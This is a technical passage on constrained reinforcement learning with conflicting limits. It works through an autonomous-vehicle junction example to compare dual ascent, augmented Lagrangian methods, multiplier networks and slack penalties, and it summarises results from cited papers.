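This is the proximal-point method, which minimises a function plus a charge for moving far from the current point. The subproblem has a solution even when $g$ itself has no minimum, which is the situation when the limits conflict. At the junction,

$$g(\lambda)=\max\{0,\;1-\lambda_A+\lambda_B\}+0.3\,\lambda_A-0.5\,\lambda_B.$$

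The graph of $g$ has a crease where $\lambda_A-\lambda_B=1$. Along the crease, $g$ equals $0.3-0.2\lambda_B$, so it decreases without bound as $\lambda_B$ grows. Dual ascent jumps back and forth across the crease, while the proximal-point method lands on it and then moves along it. Raising both multipliers by $u$ lowers $g$ by $0.2u$ and adds a proximal penalty of $u^2/\rho$, so the best step is $u=0.1\rho$.

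### The junction with a penalty parameter of 5

Both multipliers start at zero. For $x$ between 0.3 and 0.5, the first subproblem is to maximise $x-2.5\,[(x-0.3)^2+(0.5-x)^2]$. The derivative is $5-10x$, which gives $x=0.5$. This policy exceeds A's limit by 0.2, so $\lambda_A$ rises to 1, while $\lambda_B$ stays at zero. The derivative is $4-10x$ in the next subproblem and every later one.

| Iteration | $x$ | Violation of A | Violation of B | New $\lambda_A$ | New $\lambda_B$ |
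|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |

From the second iteration on, $x$ stays at 0.4 and both multipliers rise by 0.5 per iteration. An engineer who watches only the policy and its reward would think the run had converged. The only signs of trouble are the violations, which stay at 0.1, and the multipliers, which keep growing.

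The augmented method still settles with $\rho=0.1$, the step size at which dual ascent didn't settle in the previous section, so the step size alone doesn't explain the difference. It crosses fast for 14 iterations, moves to $x=0.5$ in the 15th and stays at $x=0.4$ from the 16th. Its multipliers then grow by 0.01 per iteration, which is also the average rate under dual ascent.

The size of the reward doesn't change the final policy either. If crossing fast earned 100 instead of 1, the vehicle would always cross fast for the first 28 iterations with $\rho=5$, because $\lambda_A$ would take that long to grow large enough to outweigh the reward. The next policy would be $x=0.7$, and every policy after that would be $x=0.4$. The size of the reward therefore affects the result only if the engineer stops early.

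### The last policy and the average policy

Engineers usually deploy the last policy that training produced. Under the augmented Lagrangian method at the junction, this is the compromise $x=0.4$. Under plain dual ascent, it is either $x=1$, which exceeds the collision limit by 0.7, or $x=0$, which exceeds the blocking limit by 0.5. The policies keep switching between the two, so which limit the vehicle breaks depends on when the engineer stops training. For example, after 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.1, the next policy crosses slowly and blocks the lane every time, but one update earlier or later the result could be the opposite.

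The average of the policies is much more stable. If the engineer stores every policy and draws one at random before each crossing, the vehicle crosses fast 40.9% of the time after 1,000 updates. The extra 0.9 percentage points come from the 15 fast policies at the start and shrink as the run gets longer.

The draw has to be repeated, however. If each vehicle in a fleet draws one policy and keeps it, about two in five vehicles always cross fast and the rest never do. The fleet's average costs are the same, but no single vehicle's behavior reflects the compromise.

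A mixture of many networks is also awkward to store and run. Averaging the networks' weights into one network generally produces a different policy from the mixture, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. Averaging the action probabilities works at the junction, which has only one state. With several states, the average in each state must count the policies that visit it more often more heavily.

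The augmented method avoids the mixture, but its subproblem is harder. Each update of plain dual ascent involves an ordinary unconstrained problem, whereas the augmented subproblem contains the square of an expected total, which doesn't split into a separate reward for each step. An algorithm can still follow the subproblem's gradient by using $\max\{0,\lambda_i+\rho(J_{c_i}-d_i)\}$ as the weight on cost $i$ and updating this weight as the policy changes. The network must also be able to randomise, because if it can output only $x=0$ or $x=1$, it will keep switching between them even under the augmented method.

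### The closest feasible problem

The compromise at the junction is a case of a general result. Suppose the designer raises each limit $d_i$ by an amount $s_i$. Among all the shifts that make the problem feasible, let $\bar s$ be the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. The *closest feasible problem* is

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i+\bar s_i\quad\text{for every } i.$$

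Its solutions have the highest reward among the policies that minimize the sum of squared violations. No gain in reward justifies a larger sum. At the junction $\bar s=(0.1,0.1)$, the limits become 0.4 and 0.6, and only $x=0.4$ meets both, so the reward does not affect the choice. If the vehicle also had to choose a route after the junction, and the route affected neither cost, the reward alone would determine the route.

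Chiche and Gilbert (2014) proved in *How the augmented Lagrangian algorithm can deal with an infeasible convex quadratic optimization problem* that the augmented Lagrangian method solves the closest feasible problem when the objective is convex and quadratic and the constraints are linear, which includes linear programs. They assume that the problem has a solution once its limits are shifted far enough to make it feasible. If this assumption fails, the first subproblem has no solution, so a solver detects the failure immediately.

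In their main theorem, each iteration multiplies the distance between the current violation vector and $\bar s$ by at most $L/\rho$, where $L$ depends on the problem and on how far the initial multipliers are from the optimal ones for the closest feasible problem. A larger penalty parameter $\rho$ therefore speeds convergence but tends to make the subproblems numerically harder.

This matters for solvers that adjust $\rho$ automatically. An earlier rule, which Gilbert helped develop for feasible problems, increased $\rho$ whenever the violation failed to shrink at a chosen rate. If the limits conflict, the violation can't shrink to zero. With a target of cutting it to one tenth at each iteration, the earlier rule would eventually multiply $\rho$ by ten every time. Chiche and Gilbert instead monitor the change in the violation vector between iterations, which goes to zero, so their rule keeps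 $\rho$ bounded. They also expect no numerical overflow from the diverging multipliers, because these grow by a nearly constant amount per iteration while the violation converges much faster.

*The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization with Least Constraint Violation* (Dai and Zhang, 2021) extends the analysis from quadratic programs to general convex problems with differentiable functions. The extension needs an additional assumption that the closest feasible problem has finite optimal multipliers. Under this assumption, the violations converge to $\bar s$ and the multipliers diverge. For the decision variables, the paper proves approximate optimality only along a subsequence of the iterates, and only if the iterates have a limit point.

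Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor (2025), in *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms*, removed the need for differentiable functions, finite multipliers and a convergent subsequence. One of their examples shows why requiring finite multipliers is restrictive. In the notation used here, it maximises $x$ subject to $x^2+1\le 0$ and $x\le 1$. The first constraint is impossible to satisfy, and its violation is smallest at $x=0$, where it equals 1. Allowing a violation of $1+\delta$ would raise the reward from 0 to $\sqrt\delta$, a gain of $1/\sqrt\delta$ per unit of extra violation. This rate grows without bound as $\delta$ approaches zero, so no finite multiplier can make $x=0$ the best choice. Dai and Zhang's theorem therefore doesn't apply, but the method still converges to $x=0$. With $\rho=5$ and zero initial multipliers,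 $x$ is about $0.1/k$ after $k$ iterations.

Andrews and colleagues replace the old assumptions with a condition on *recession directions*. A recession direction of the constraints is one in which the decision variables can move forever while the violation stays within a fixed bound. A recession direction of the objective is one in which the objective never gets worse, however far the variables move. If the constraints and the objective share no recession direction, and the closest feasible problem has a finite value, the distance from the iterates to that problem's solution set goes to zero.

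The condition excludes, for example, a problem where a variable $z$ appears in no constraint and adds $1-e^{-z}$ to the reward. Increasing $z$ always raises the reward a little, so there is no best value and $z$ grows forever. The violation still converges to its minimum, because that part of the theorem holds without the condition.

A finite discounted CMDP satisfies the condition when its decision variables are the visit frequencies, because these are non-negative and have a fixed total, so they are bounded. Since the objective and constraints are also linear, Andrews and colleagues can show that, with a constant penalty parameter, the errors in the violation and the reward shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$.

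The theorem also allows approximate solutions of the subproblems, but the errors must shrink quickly. The paper gives a sufficient error schedule for a constant penalty parameter, which at $\rho=5$ requires solving the tenth subproblem to within about 0.0000002 of its best value. A linear-programming solver can do this, but reinforcement learning from noisy trial runs usually can't, so in that setting the theorem indicates how the method tends to behave but doesn't guarantee it. *Leveraging augmented-Lagrangian techniques for differentiating over infeasible quadratic programs in machine learning* (Bambade, Schramm and colleagues, 2024) describes a related application to networks that contain a quadratic program as a layer, which may become infeasible during training.

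### How units change the compromise

Least squares looks like a neutral way to share out the violation, but it depends on the units in which the costs are measured. Suppose the road-safety office counts collisions per ten crossings instead of per crossing. Constraint A becomes $10x\le 3$. The vehicle, the limit and the set of policies that satisfy it are all the same as before. The sum of squared violations, however, is now

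$$(10x-3)^2+(0.5-x)^2,$$

and its minimum is at $x=30.5/101$, or about 0.302, instead of 0.4. In the original units, A's violation falls from 0.1 to 0.002, and B's rises from 0.1 to 0.198. Almost the whole conflict now falls on the ambulances because of a change in bookkeeping.

| Units for cost A, relative to the original | $x$ | Violation of A | Violation of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten times coarser | 0.498 | 0.198 | 0.002 |
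| original | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| twice as fine | 0.340 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| ten times finer | 0.302 | 0.002 | 0.198 |

The violations are in the original units. Making a unit ten times finer multiplies that constraint's weight by a hundred, because the violation is squared. Recording energy in joules instead of kilojoules would multiply the energy constraint's weight by a million. Plain dual ascent does not avoid this problem, since its long-run average at the junction also moves to 0.302.

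A constraint's units are easy to overlook because they don't affect the solution of a feasible problem. Rescaling a constraint leaves the feasible set unchanged, and its multiplier rescales in the opposite direction. An engineer could therefore use the same code for years before a conflict between constraints made the units affect the solution.

Dividing each cost by its limit removes the units, but this choice of scaling favours whichever constraint has the tighter limit. At the junction it gives $x\approx 0.353$, with collisions 18% over their limit and blocking 29% over. Repeating a constraint also changes the answer. If two agencies each submit the collision limit and the engineer includes both copies, $x$ becomes about 0.367.

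The compromise also depends on which constraints the method may violate. Andrews and colleagues write the same problem in three ways and get a different closest feasible problem each time. One version always enforces the equality constraints, while another measures the solution's distance from the set of points that satisfy them.

In a CMDP, the equations that link visit frequencies to the dynamics must always hold. At the junction, this means the probabilities of crossing fast and slowly must add up to 1. If the method treated this requirement as another constraint, it would spread the gap of 0.2 equally over all three constraints. The probabilities would then be about 0.367 and 0.567, which add up to only 0.933, so no policy could have them.

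A designer who wants some constraints to take priority over others has to build that into the method, for instance by using two penalty levels. As its weight becomes large, a quadratic penalty on slack variables leads to the same kind of least-squares compromise and the same dependence on units.

### Non-convex problems and infeasible stationary points

Expected costs are linear in the visit frequencies, but they are generally not convex functions of a neural network's weights, so the convergence theorems for convex problems don't cover most deep reinforcement learning. Local optimization can then stop at an *infeasible stationary point*. *An augmented Lagrangian method for equality constrained optimization with rapid infeasibility detection capabilities* (Armand and Tran, 2018) defines this for constraints of the form $c(x)=0$ as a point where $c(x)$ is nonzero but the gradient of $\tfrac12\|c(x)\|^2$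 is zero. The constraints are violated there, and no small change in $x$ reduces the squared violation to first order.

Such points can exist even if the problem is feasible. Suppose B is the only constraint and a network with a single weight controls the vehicle. As the weight increases, $x$ rises to 0.35, falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.9. The network can therefore satisfy B, which requires $x\ge 0.5$. But a local optimizer that starts on the first slope stops at 0.35, because a small change to the weight in either direction would increase the violation and lower the reward. With $\rho=5$, the multiplier then rises by 0.75 per iteration indefinitely, as it would if 0.35 were the highest possible value of $x$.

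*Optimality properties of an Augmented Lagrangian method on infeasible problems* (Birgin, Martínez and Prudente, 2014) analyses a different version of the method on non-convex problems. This version keeps the multipliers it uses within fixed bounds and increases the penalty parameter whenever the constraint violation does not fall enough, so the penalty parameter goes to infinity on an infeasible problem. If the solver finds only approximate stationary points of the subproblems, as is usual for large problems, the guarantee about the violation is weaker than in the convex case. Limit points are stationary, in an approximate sense, for the sum of squared violations, but they need not have the smallest violation, even among nearby points. The paper also proves that they satisfy an optimality condition for the objective, though only on a subset of the points that minimise infeasibility.

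Stronger results require solving every subproblem globally, up to an error that goes to zero. Limit points then have the smallest possible sum of squared violations, but not necessarily the best objective among points with that sum. Birgin and colleagues show this with a problem that maximises $x$ subject to $x=1$, $x=-1$ and $2(x^2-1)=0$. The sum of squared violations is smallest at two points, about 0.866 and −0.866, and the first has the better objective. With multiplier bounds of −1 and 3, the method converges to −0.866. The multipliers stay at their bounds and their terms outweigh the original objective, which pushes the method towards a lower $x$.

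Resetting the multipliers to zero whenever they exceed their bounds corrects this. The method then finds the best objective value among the points with the least violation, provided it still solves the subproblems globally. No practical algorithm can guarantee global solutions for a large neural network.

For problems with equality constraints, Armand and Tran's algorithm gradually reduces the weight of the objective while it is still far from satisfying the constraints and making too little progress. If the iterates stay bounded and never approach a feasible point, every limit point is an infeasible stationary point. The algorithm detects this much faster than the version it modifies, but if the weight of the objective goes to zero, the objective no longer helps to choose among policies with equal violation. Armand and Tran suggest restarting from a different point to look for a feasible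 solution. If many restarts end with the same violations, a real conflict between the constraints becomes more plausible, but the restarts could all have missed the same feasible region.

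## How infeasibility destabilises reinforcement learning

The junction calculations so far used the exact value of each action. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks estimate these values from experience, and growing multipliers make the estimates less reliable. A learner with conflicting limits may therefore fail to reach even the compromise $x=0.4$. Its value estimates can diverge and its performance can collapse, and it may not recover after someone corrects the limits.

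### How a growing multiplier affects the actor and the critic

Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms are *actor-critic* methods, which train two kinds of network together. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* predicts $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward the system will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy afterwards. The actor uses these predictions to shift probability towards better actions. The critic learns by moving its prediction towards a target,

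$$y=r(s,a)+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. The target contains one of the critic's own predictions, so an error in one state can spread to the states that lead to it.

The simplest Lagrangian version trains one critic on the combined reward $r-\sum_i\lambda_i c_i$, so every multiplier update changes what the critic has to predict. Suppose the vehicle meets the junction at every time step and $\gamma=0.99$. If both multipliers rise by 0.01, the combined reward at each step falls by 0.01 and the long-run value of every policy falls by 1. The critic has to lower all its predictions by 1 after each such update, although nothing about the junction has changed.

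*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki et al., 2019) describes the resulting instability in training robots to reach a minimum level of task success with little effort. The multiplier grows until the robot learns to succeed, so the combined value can become very large. Actor-critic methods are especially sensitive to large values and to swings in them.

Large values are a problem because the actor uses only the difference in value between actions, which stays small. The table below uses the multipliers from the dual ascent run with a step size of 0.1 and leaves out the constant terms for the limits.

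| Updates so far | Combined reward, fast | Combined reward, slow | Difference | 1% of the combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.90 | −0.85 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | −9.90 | −9.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | −99.90 | −99.85 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

After 100 updates, a critic that is accurate to 1% can still rank the actions correctly. After 1,000 updates, its typical error is twice the difference in value between the actions, and after 10,000 it is twenty times that difference. The actor's updates then mostly reflect the critic's errors.

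Some algorithms train separate critics for the reward and for each cost, and apply the multipliers only when combining the critics' predictions to update the actor. The critics' targets then no longer change whenever a multiplier does. But this step still multiplies each cost critic's error by that cost's multiplier, so the loss of precision remains.

The actor's updates also grow, because the gradient it follows, $\nabla J-\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla J_{c_i}$, gets larger as the multipliers rise. With a fixed learning rate, the policy changes more at each step, and the critic has to evaluate behaviour for which it has little data. Common optimizers such as Adam limit this effect by dividing each step by the recent size of the gradient, but they can't restore the reward's influence. After 10,000 updates at the junction, the reward has a weight of 1 and the two costs have a combined weight of about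 201, so with noisy estimates the actor learns almost nothing about the task.

### Why the multiplier stays too high afterwards

Dual ascent adds up every past violation, and the total shrinks only when the constraint is later satisfied. Suppose the city drops constraint B after 1,000 updates. The correct multiplier for A alone is 1, but $\lambda_A$ has reached 10.90. The vehicle now always crosses slowly, which keeps it 0.3 below the collision limit, so $\lambda_A$ falls by 0.03 per update and takes 330 updates to reach 1. During those updates the vehicle earns no reward, although it could safely cross fast 30% of the time.

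Recovery takes longer if the corrected limits are only just feasible. Suppose the city instead relaxes B's limit from 0.5 to 0.75, so that any $x$ from 0.25 to 0.3 is feasible. The two costs now add up to 0.05 less than the two limits combined, whatever the vehicle does. The sum of the multipliers, which had risen by 0.02 per update, now falls by only 0.005 per update. It takes 3,950 updates to fall from 20.75 to its correct value of 1, nearly four times as long as the conflict lasted.

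The number of updates needed to recover is roughly the excess in the multiplier divided by the product of the step size and the margin. A larger step size doesn't shorten the recovery relative to the length of the conflict, because it also makes the multiplier rise faster. Control engineers call this effect integral windup. An engineer who changes a limit by hand can reset the multiplier at the same time. But if the constraint was feasible all along and the policy has only just learned to satisfy it, nobody may notice that the multiplier needs to be reset.

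These calculations also assume that the policy responds correctly to the multipliers. If the critic has already diverged, the policy may keep violating the constraint even after it becomes feasible, so the multiplier won't fall.

### An agent that must never touch the ground

Roy and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this kind of failure. Their agent has to reach a green tile in a small arena, and it can walk, turn, jump and stop to recharge its energy. To simulate a constraint that takes a long time to satisfy, they required the agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, for the first 7.5 million steps of training. They replaced this with a feasible constraint for the last 2.5 million steps.

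The agent learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly so that it keeps exploring. In the version with ordinary multipliers, the multiplier on the impossible constraint kept increasing, the critic's prediction error diverged and the agent's performance collapsed. The other version normalised the multipliers so that the weights on the reward and the constraints always added up to 1, and its multiplier and critic error stayed bounded.

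The learner collapsed despite two safeguards. It used separate critics for the reward and the costs, and it used Adam for all its updates. Roy and colleagues attribute the collapse to ever larger changes in the policy, but they don't isolate what caused them. One plausible cause is errors in the cost critic, magnified by the multiplier. Another is that the bonus for randomness, like the reward, became negligible next to the penalty.

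The feasible phase was also only a third as long as the impossible one. In the arena experiments, the learner updated its multipliers every 2,000 steps, so it made 3,750 updates before the change and 1,250 after it. Even if the ordinary multiplier had immediately started falling as fast as it had risen, it would have lost only a third of its value by the end.

Updating the multipliers more often can make them overshoot. Roy and colleagues saw this in preliminary experiments when they updated the multipliers very often on large samples that included data from older policies. The samples still contained violations that the current policy no longer produced.

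The experiment tested a single impossible constraint in one simple environment, not two reasonable constraints that conflict. The growth argument is the same in both cases, because an infeasibility certificate can put all its weight on one constraint. However, the experiment can't show how an actor-critic learner divides the violation between constraints, because it had only one.

### Five constraints that the agent could satisfy together

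In another experiment, Roy and colleagues imposed five constraints that could all be satisfied together. Three were the earlier requirements about the marker, the forbidden terrain and the energy reserve. The other two required the agent to stay on the ground at least 60% of the time and below a speed limit 99% of the time.

When trained with each constraint separately, the agent learned to satisfy it and reach the goal within 3 million steps. With all five together, it satisfied the constraints but failed the task completely, even after 10 million steps. It had settled on a trivial behaviour that it could hardly change without breaking a constraint.

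Normalised multipliers contributed to this failure. They give the reward only the weight left over from the constraints, so the reward has little influence while the agent is still looking for a feasible policy. When the agent finds one, it may be far from any feasible policy that also reaches the goal, with infeasible policies in between.

Roy and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a sixth constraint, which required the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. This constraint had its own multiplier, which rose when the agent failed to reach the goal and gave it an incentive to pass through infeasible policies. The agent eventually satisfied all the constraints and completed the task.

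The success constraint provides feedback only when the agent reaches the goal, which an untrained agent rarely does. A second version weighted the ordinary reward, which also gives small bonuses for getting closer to the goal, by either its own weight or the success constraint's weight, whichever was larger. The agent then learned much faster. The method also worked in a larger environment with buildings, uneven terrain and four behavioural constraints, where training took up to 50 million steps and the required success rate was 80%.

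This success shows that the six constraints were jointly feasible. The original failure came from the path training took, but someone who saw only the failed run could easily have blamed the limits. The same repair would do harm if the limits did conflict. Suppose an engineer at the junction adds a success constraint that requires $x\ge 0.99$. Dual ascent then balances the new constraint against A, and the long-run share of fast crossings rises from 0.4 to 0.645. Constraint B is satisfied, but the vehicle exceeds the collision limit by 0.345 instead of 0.1.

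### How much depends on the multiplier

Multiplier methods are also unreliable on standard benchmarks, where the limits don't conflict. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025, revised March 2026) measured this in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with safety costs. In four tasks, a small robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four, a body with legs has to run as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit. They trained the policies with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm that restricts how far each update can move the policy.

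They first trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, to map the best trade-off between reward and cost. They then compared three ways of meeting a given limit. One was the fixed multiplier that best suited the limit, and another was ordinary dual ascent. The third was a PID controller, a standard device from control engineering, which Adam Stooke and others had adapted to multipliers in 2020. It sets

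$$\lambda_k=\max\{0,\;K_P\,\xi_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\partial_k\},$$

where $\xi_k$ is the current cost minus the limit, $I_k$ is the running total of these differences (never below zero), $\partial_k$ is the latest increase in cost, and the three $K$s are constants. Ordinary dual ascent uses only the running total, so it reacts late and overshoots. The first term responds to a violation immediately, and the last responds while the cost is still rising. Spoor and colleagues set $K_D$ to zero, as is common in practice.

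The study tested each method under two limits per task, with ten runs of 35 million steps for each combination. It comprised 2,480 runs, including those with fixed multipliers. The table counts each method's results across the 16 combinations of task and limit, based on average cost and reward at the end of training.

| Method | Average cost within the limit | Highest reward among methods within the limit |
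|---|---|---|
| Best fixed multiplier | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Dual ascent | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| PID | 9 of 16 | 6 |

Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best, and that the ranking can change with the cost limit even on the same task. In the Goal task, where the robot has to reach a series of targets, dual ascent met a limit of 10 with an average cost of 9.1 and a reward of 6.6. PID had a reward of 22.3, but its average cost of 27.5 exceeded the limit. Results also varied widely between runs. With the best fixed multiplier for a limit of 25, the four-legged Ant had an average reward of about −2,600 with a standard deviation of about 6,700.

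In one of the 16 cases, the Goal task with a limit of 25, all three methods missed the limit. Each method had ten runs, and their average costs were 25.5, 25.5 and 30.8. The limit was clearly feasible, because dual ascent had already reached a cost of 9.1 on the same task when the limit was 10. An engineer who saw only the results for the limit of 25 might suspect that it was infeasible.

The study doesn't test infeasible limits. Its implementation makes the weights on reward and cost sum to 1, so growing gradients can't explain the variation. PID would not stop the multipliers from growing under a conflict, because its running total accumulates violations exactly as dual ascent does and its other two terms are bounded. An engineer would have to cap the running total, and Spoor and colleagues' settings include a maximum penalty of 100.

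### Conflicts in only some states

So far, each limit has applied to an average over everything the system does. Limits of this kind can all be met even when they conflict in some states. Suppose an ambulance approaches at one crossing in ten, and blocking adds to constraint B's cost only then. Averaged over all crossings, the blocking cost can't exceed 0.1, so a limit of 0.5 is always met. The vehicle can cross fast 30% of the time and meet both limits on average. But if the limits must hold separately whenever an ambulance approaches, they conflict as before.

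*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) aims to enforce a limit on the expected future cost from each state separately. No policy can meet the limit from an infeasible state, such as one where a car is already moving too fast to stop within the free distance. A better policy might have slowed down earlier and avoided that state.

Yang and colleagues make this dependence on earlier actions precise. A state is *initially feasible* if some policy, starting from that state, satisfies the constraint used in training. It is *endlessly feasible* if it and every later state are initially feasible, whichever permitted policy the system follows. In their example, a car follows another and only has to avoid a collision at the next time step. A car that approaches much too fast still satisfies this constraint, so the state is initially feasible. A few steps later, no amount of braking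 can prevent a collision, because the constraint did not require the car to slow down while it still could.

They also prove that the largest endlessly feasible region, taken over all possible training constraints, contains exactly the states from which some policy can stay safe forever. A violation is unavoidable from any state outside this region.

### Networks that give each state its own multiplier

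A limit that applies in every state needs a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for every state. A robot can be in infinitely many states, so Ma and colleagues train a *multiplier network*, which takes the state as input and outputs the multiplier. Bohez and colleagues had already used such a network and noticed that a fixed requirement may be impossible to meet in some states. For example, a pendulum can't meet a requirement to stay upright while it is still swinging up.

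Ma and colleagues prove that the multiplier of an infeasible state tends to infinity under dual ascent, provided the violation stays above some positive minimum. The reason is the same as for a single impossible constraint. This suggests a way to interpret the network's multipliers: zero means the state is safe with room to spare, a positive, finite value means the limit restricts what the policy can do, and a value that tends to infinity means the state is infeasible.

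A network can't output infinity, so Ma and colleagues treat any multiplier above 2 as infinite in their navigation tasks. They chose this threshold based on the scale of the rewards and costs, so it wouldn't carry over to other tasks. For example, the correct multiplier at the junction with constraint A alone is 1. If crossing fast earned 100 instead of 1, the correct multiplier would be 100, which is above the threshold even though the constraint would be just as feasible.

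In one test episode, a moving block came close to the robot and the multiplier rose above 2. The robot turned away and waited. Once the block had passed, the multiplier dropped quickly and the robot went on to its target. The multiplier could drop quickly because each state has its own, whereas a single multiplier for all states would have needed many updates to fall.

Their method also made individual episodes much safer. The robot's rate of dangerous actions was supposed to stay below 10%, and the comparison methods all applied this limit to the average over starting states.

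| Task and method | Reward | Dangerous actions | Test episodes above 10%, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button, multiplier network | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| Point-Button, three methods with an average limit | 18.8 to 25.7 | 10.5% to 13.2% | 52 to 73 |
| Car-Goal, multiplier network | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| Car-Goal, three methods with an average limit | 11.0 to 18.6 | 9.8% to 16.7% | 47 to 77 |

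One of the comparison methods met the limit on average in the Car-Goal task, at 9.8%, but exceeded it in 47 of 100 test episodes. The multiplier network's episodes were safer, but it earned the lowest reward in both tasks. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method still oscillates and is sensitive to how the multiplier network is updated.

The proof that infeasible multipliers diverge treats each state's multiplier as a separate number, but a network computes all of them from the same weights $w$. To first order, a dual ascent step changes the multiplier in state $s$ by

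$$\Delta\lambda(s)\approx\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\big(\nabla_w\lambda(s)\cdot\nabla_w\lambda(s')\big)\,\big(v_c(s')-d\big)\Big],$$

where $v_c(s')$ is the expected future cost from state $s'$ and $d$ is the limit. The product of gradients measures how strongly the two states share weights. If they share a lot, a violation in one raises the multiplier in the other.

In the ambulance example, suppose constraint A's multiplier is $a$ at an ordinary crossing and $a+b$ when an ambulance approaches, so both situations share $a$. B has its own multiplier, which applies only when an ambulance approaches. With an ambulance, the vehicle still crosses fast 40% of the time in the long run, above A's limit of 30%, while $b$ grows forever. This persistent violation also pushes $a$ upwards. For $a$ to stay near 1, ordinary crossings must on average stay below the limit, so the vehicle becomes overcautious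 there even though the constraints don't conflict. If one crossing in ten involves an ambulance, the share of ordinary crossings made fast falls from 30% to about 28.9%. If every second crossing does, it falls to 20%.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this sharing as the reason multiplier networks oscillate more than single multipliers. The multipliers lag behind the policy, so they first penalise a violation too little and then overshoot. The network spreads both errors to neighbouring states, so safe areas near a hazard can end up with high penalties. Once the policy avoids a dangerous area, the training data contain fewer examples of it, and the network may also forget the penalty that kept the policy away.

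Their remedy has two parts. They add the quadratic penalty of the augmented Lagrangian method, which responds to a violation at once instead of waiting for the multiplier to grow. They also replace the dual ascent step on the network's weights. For each sampled state, they compute the value that the multiplier should have after the update,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\{0,\;\lambda(s)+\rho\,(v_c(s)-d)\},$$

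and train the network to reproduce these values by minimising the squared error. Where the target is positive, the first step of this training has the same direction as ordinary dual ascent. Later steps towards the same target can correct the side effects, because a neighbouring state whose multiplier rose by mistake now differs from its own target.

Zhang and colleagues built this into SAC and tested it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of 4 million steps each. They updated the multiplier network every 200 policy steps and capped $\rho$ at 5. They compared the method with seven others, including a single multiplier, PID and the multiplier network of Ma and colleagues. The single multiplier and the earlier network oscillated strongly. PID was steadier but often got less reward. The new method had the highest reward and the lowest cost when results were averaged over the last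 tenth of training and normalised across tasks. The paper presents these results only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly.

A further comparison kept the quadratic penalty but went back to training the network with ordinary dual ascent. Training oscillated more and ended with worse reward and safety, so the penalty alone doesn't account for the improvement. The new network also learned more informative multipliers. As the robot's speed increased, it raised the penalty around obstacles, where the robot would need more room to brake. The earlier network gave nearly everything a high penalty at high speeds.

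Zhang and colleagues prove that their multipliers converge, but the proof assumes a convex problem for which optimal multipliers exist. An infeasible state has no optimal multiplier. The multiplier target for such a state rises by $\rho$ times the violation at every update, so the network has to fit a value that grows without bound next to states where the correct value is finite. Training towards a target reduces accidental spread between states, but it also makes the network fit this growth more closely. The experiments don't include states made infeasible on purpose, so they don't show how long the network could keep the growing values separate from the finite ones.

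## Slack variables and penalty weights

Multipliers diverge because dual ascent keeps increasing the multiplier on a violation that no policy can remove. An engineer can avoid this by fixing a penalty weight for each violation in advance. The problem then has a solution even if the constraints conflict, and the weights determine which constraints that solution violates and by how much.

### The softened problem

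A *slack variable* $s_i\ge 0$ lets cost $i$ exceed its limit by $s_i$, and a *penalty weight* $w_i$ is the price of each unit of slack. The softened problem is

$$\max_{\pi,\;s\ge 0}\; J(\pi)-\sum_i w_i\,s_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i+s_i\quad\text{for every } i.$$

Every policy can meet these constraints, because the slack can be as large as necessary. Slack lowers the objective, so in the best solution each $s_i$ equals the violation of constraint $i$.

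A fixed Lagrange multiplier penalizes every unit of cost, while a penalty weight penalizes only the cost above the limit. With constraint A alone at the junction, a multiplier fixed at 10 gives the objective $x-10(x-0.3)$, and the best policy always crosses slowly. A penalty weight of 10 gives $x-10\max\{0,\,x-0.3\}$, and the best policy crosses fast 30% of the time, because fast crossings incur no penalty up to the limit. However, softening a constraint with weight $w_i$ has the same effect as capping its multiplier at $w_i$.

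### Exact penalties

Ideally, softening the constraints of a feasible problem should not change its solution. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) requires this of its penalty, which must be zero when the slack is zero and must preserve the original solution if one exists. A linear penalty meets these requirements if every weight is larger than the optimal multiplier for its constraint. Optimization theorists call such a penalty *exact*.

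The proof is short. Write $v_i(\pi)$ for the violation of constraint $i$. The largest value of the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers is $J^*$, so every policy satisfies

$$J(\pi)\;\le\; J^*+\sum_i\lambda_i^*\big(J_{c_i}(\pi)-d_i\big)\;\le\; J^*+\sum_i\lambda_i^*\,v_i(\pi).$$

Subtracting the penalty from both sides gives

$$J(\pi)-\sum_i w_i\,v_i(\pi)\;\le\; J^*-\sum_i(w_i-\lambda_i^*)\,v_i(\pi).$$

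If each $w_i$ is larger than $\lambda_i^*$, any policy with a violation scores less than $J^*$. The original solution has no violation and scores $J^*$, so it remains optimal.

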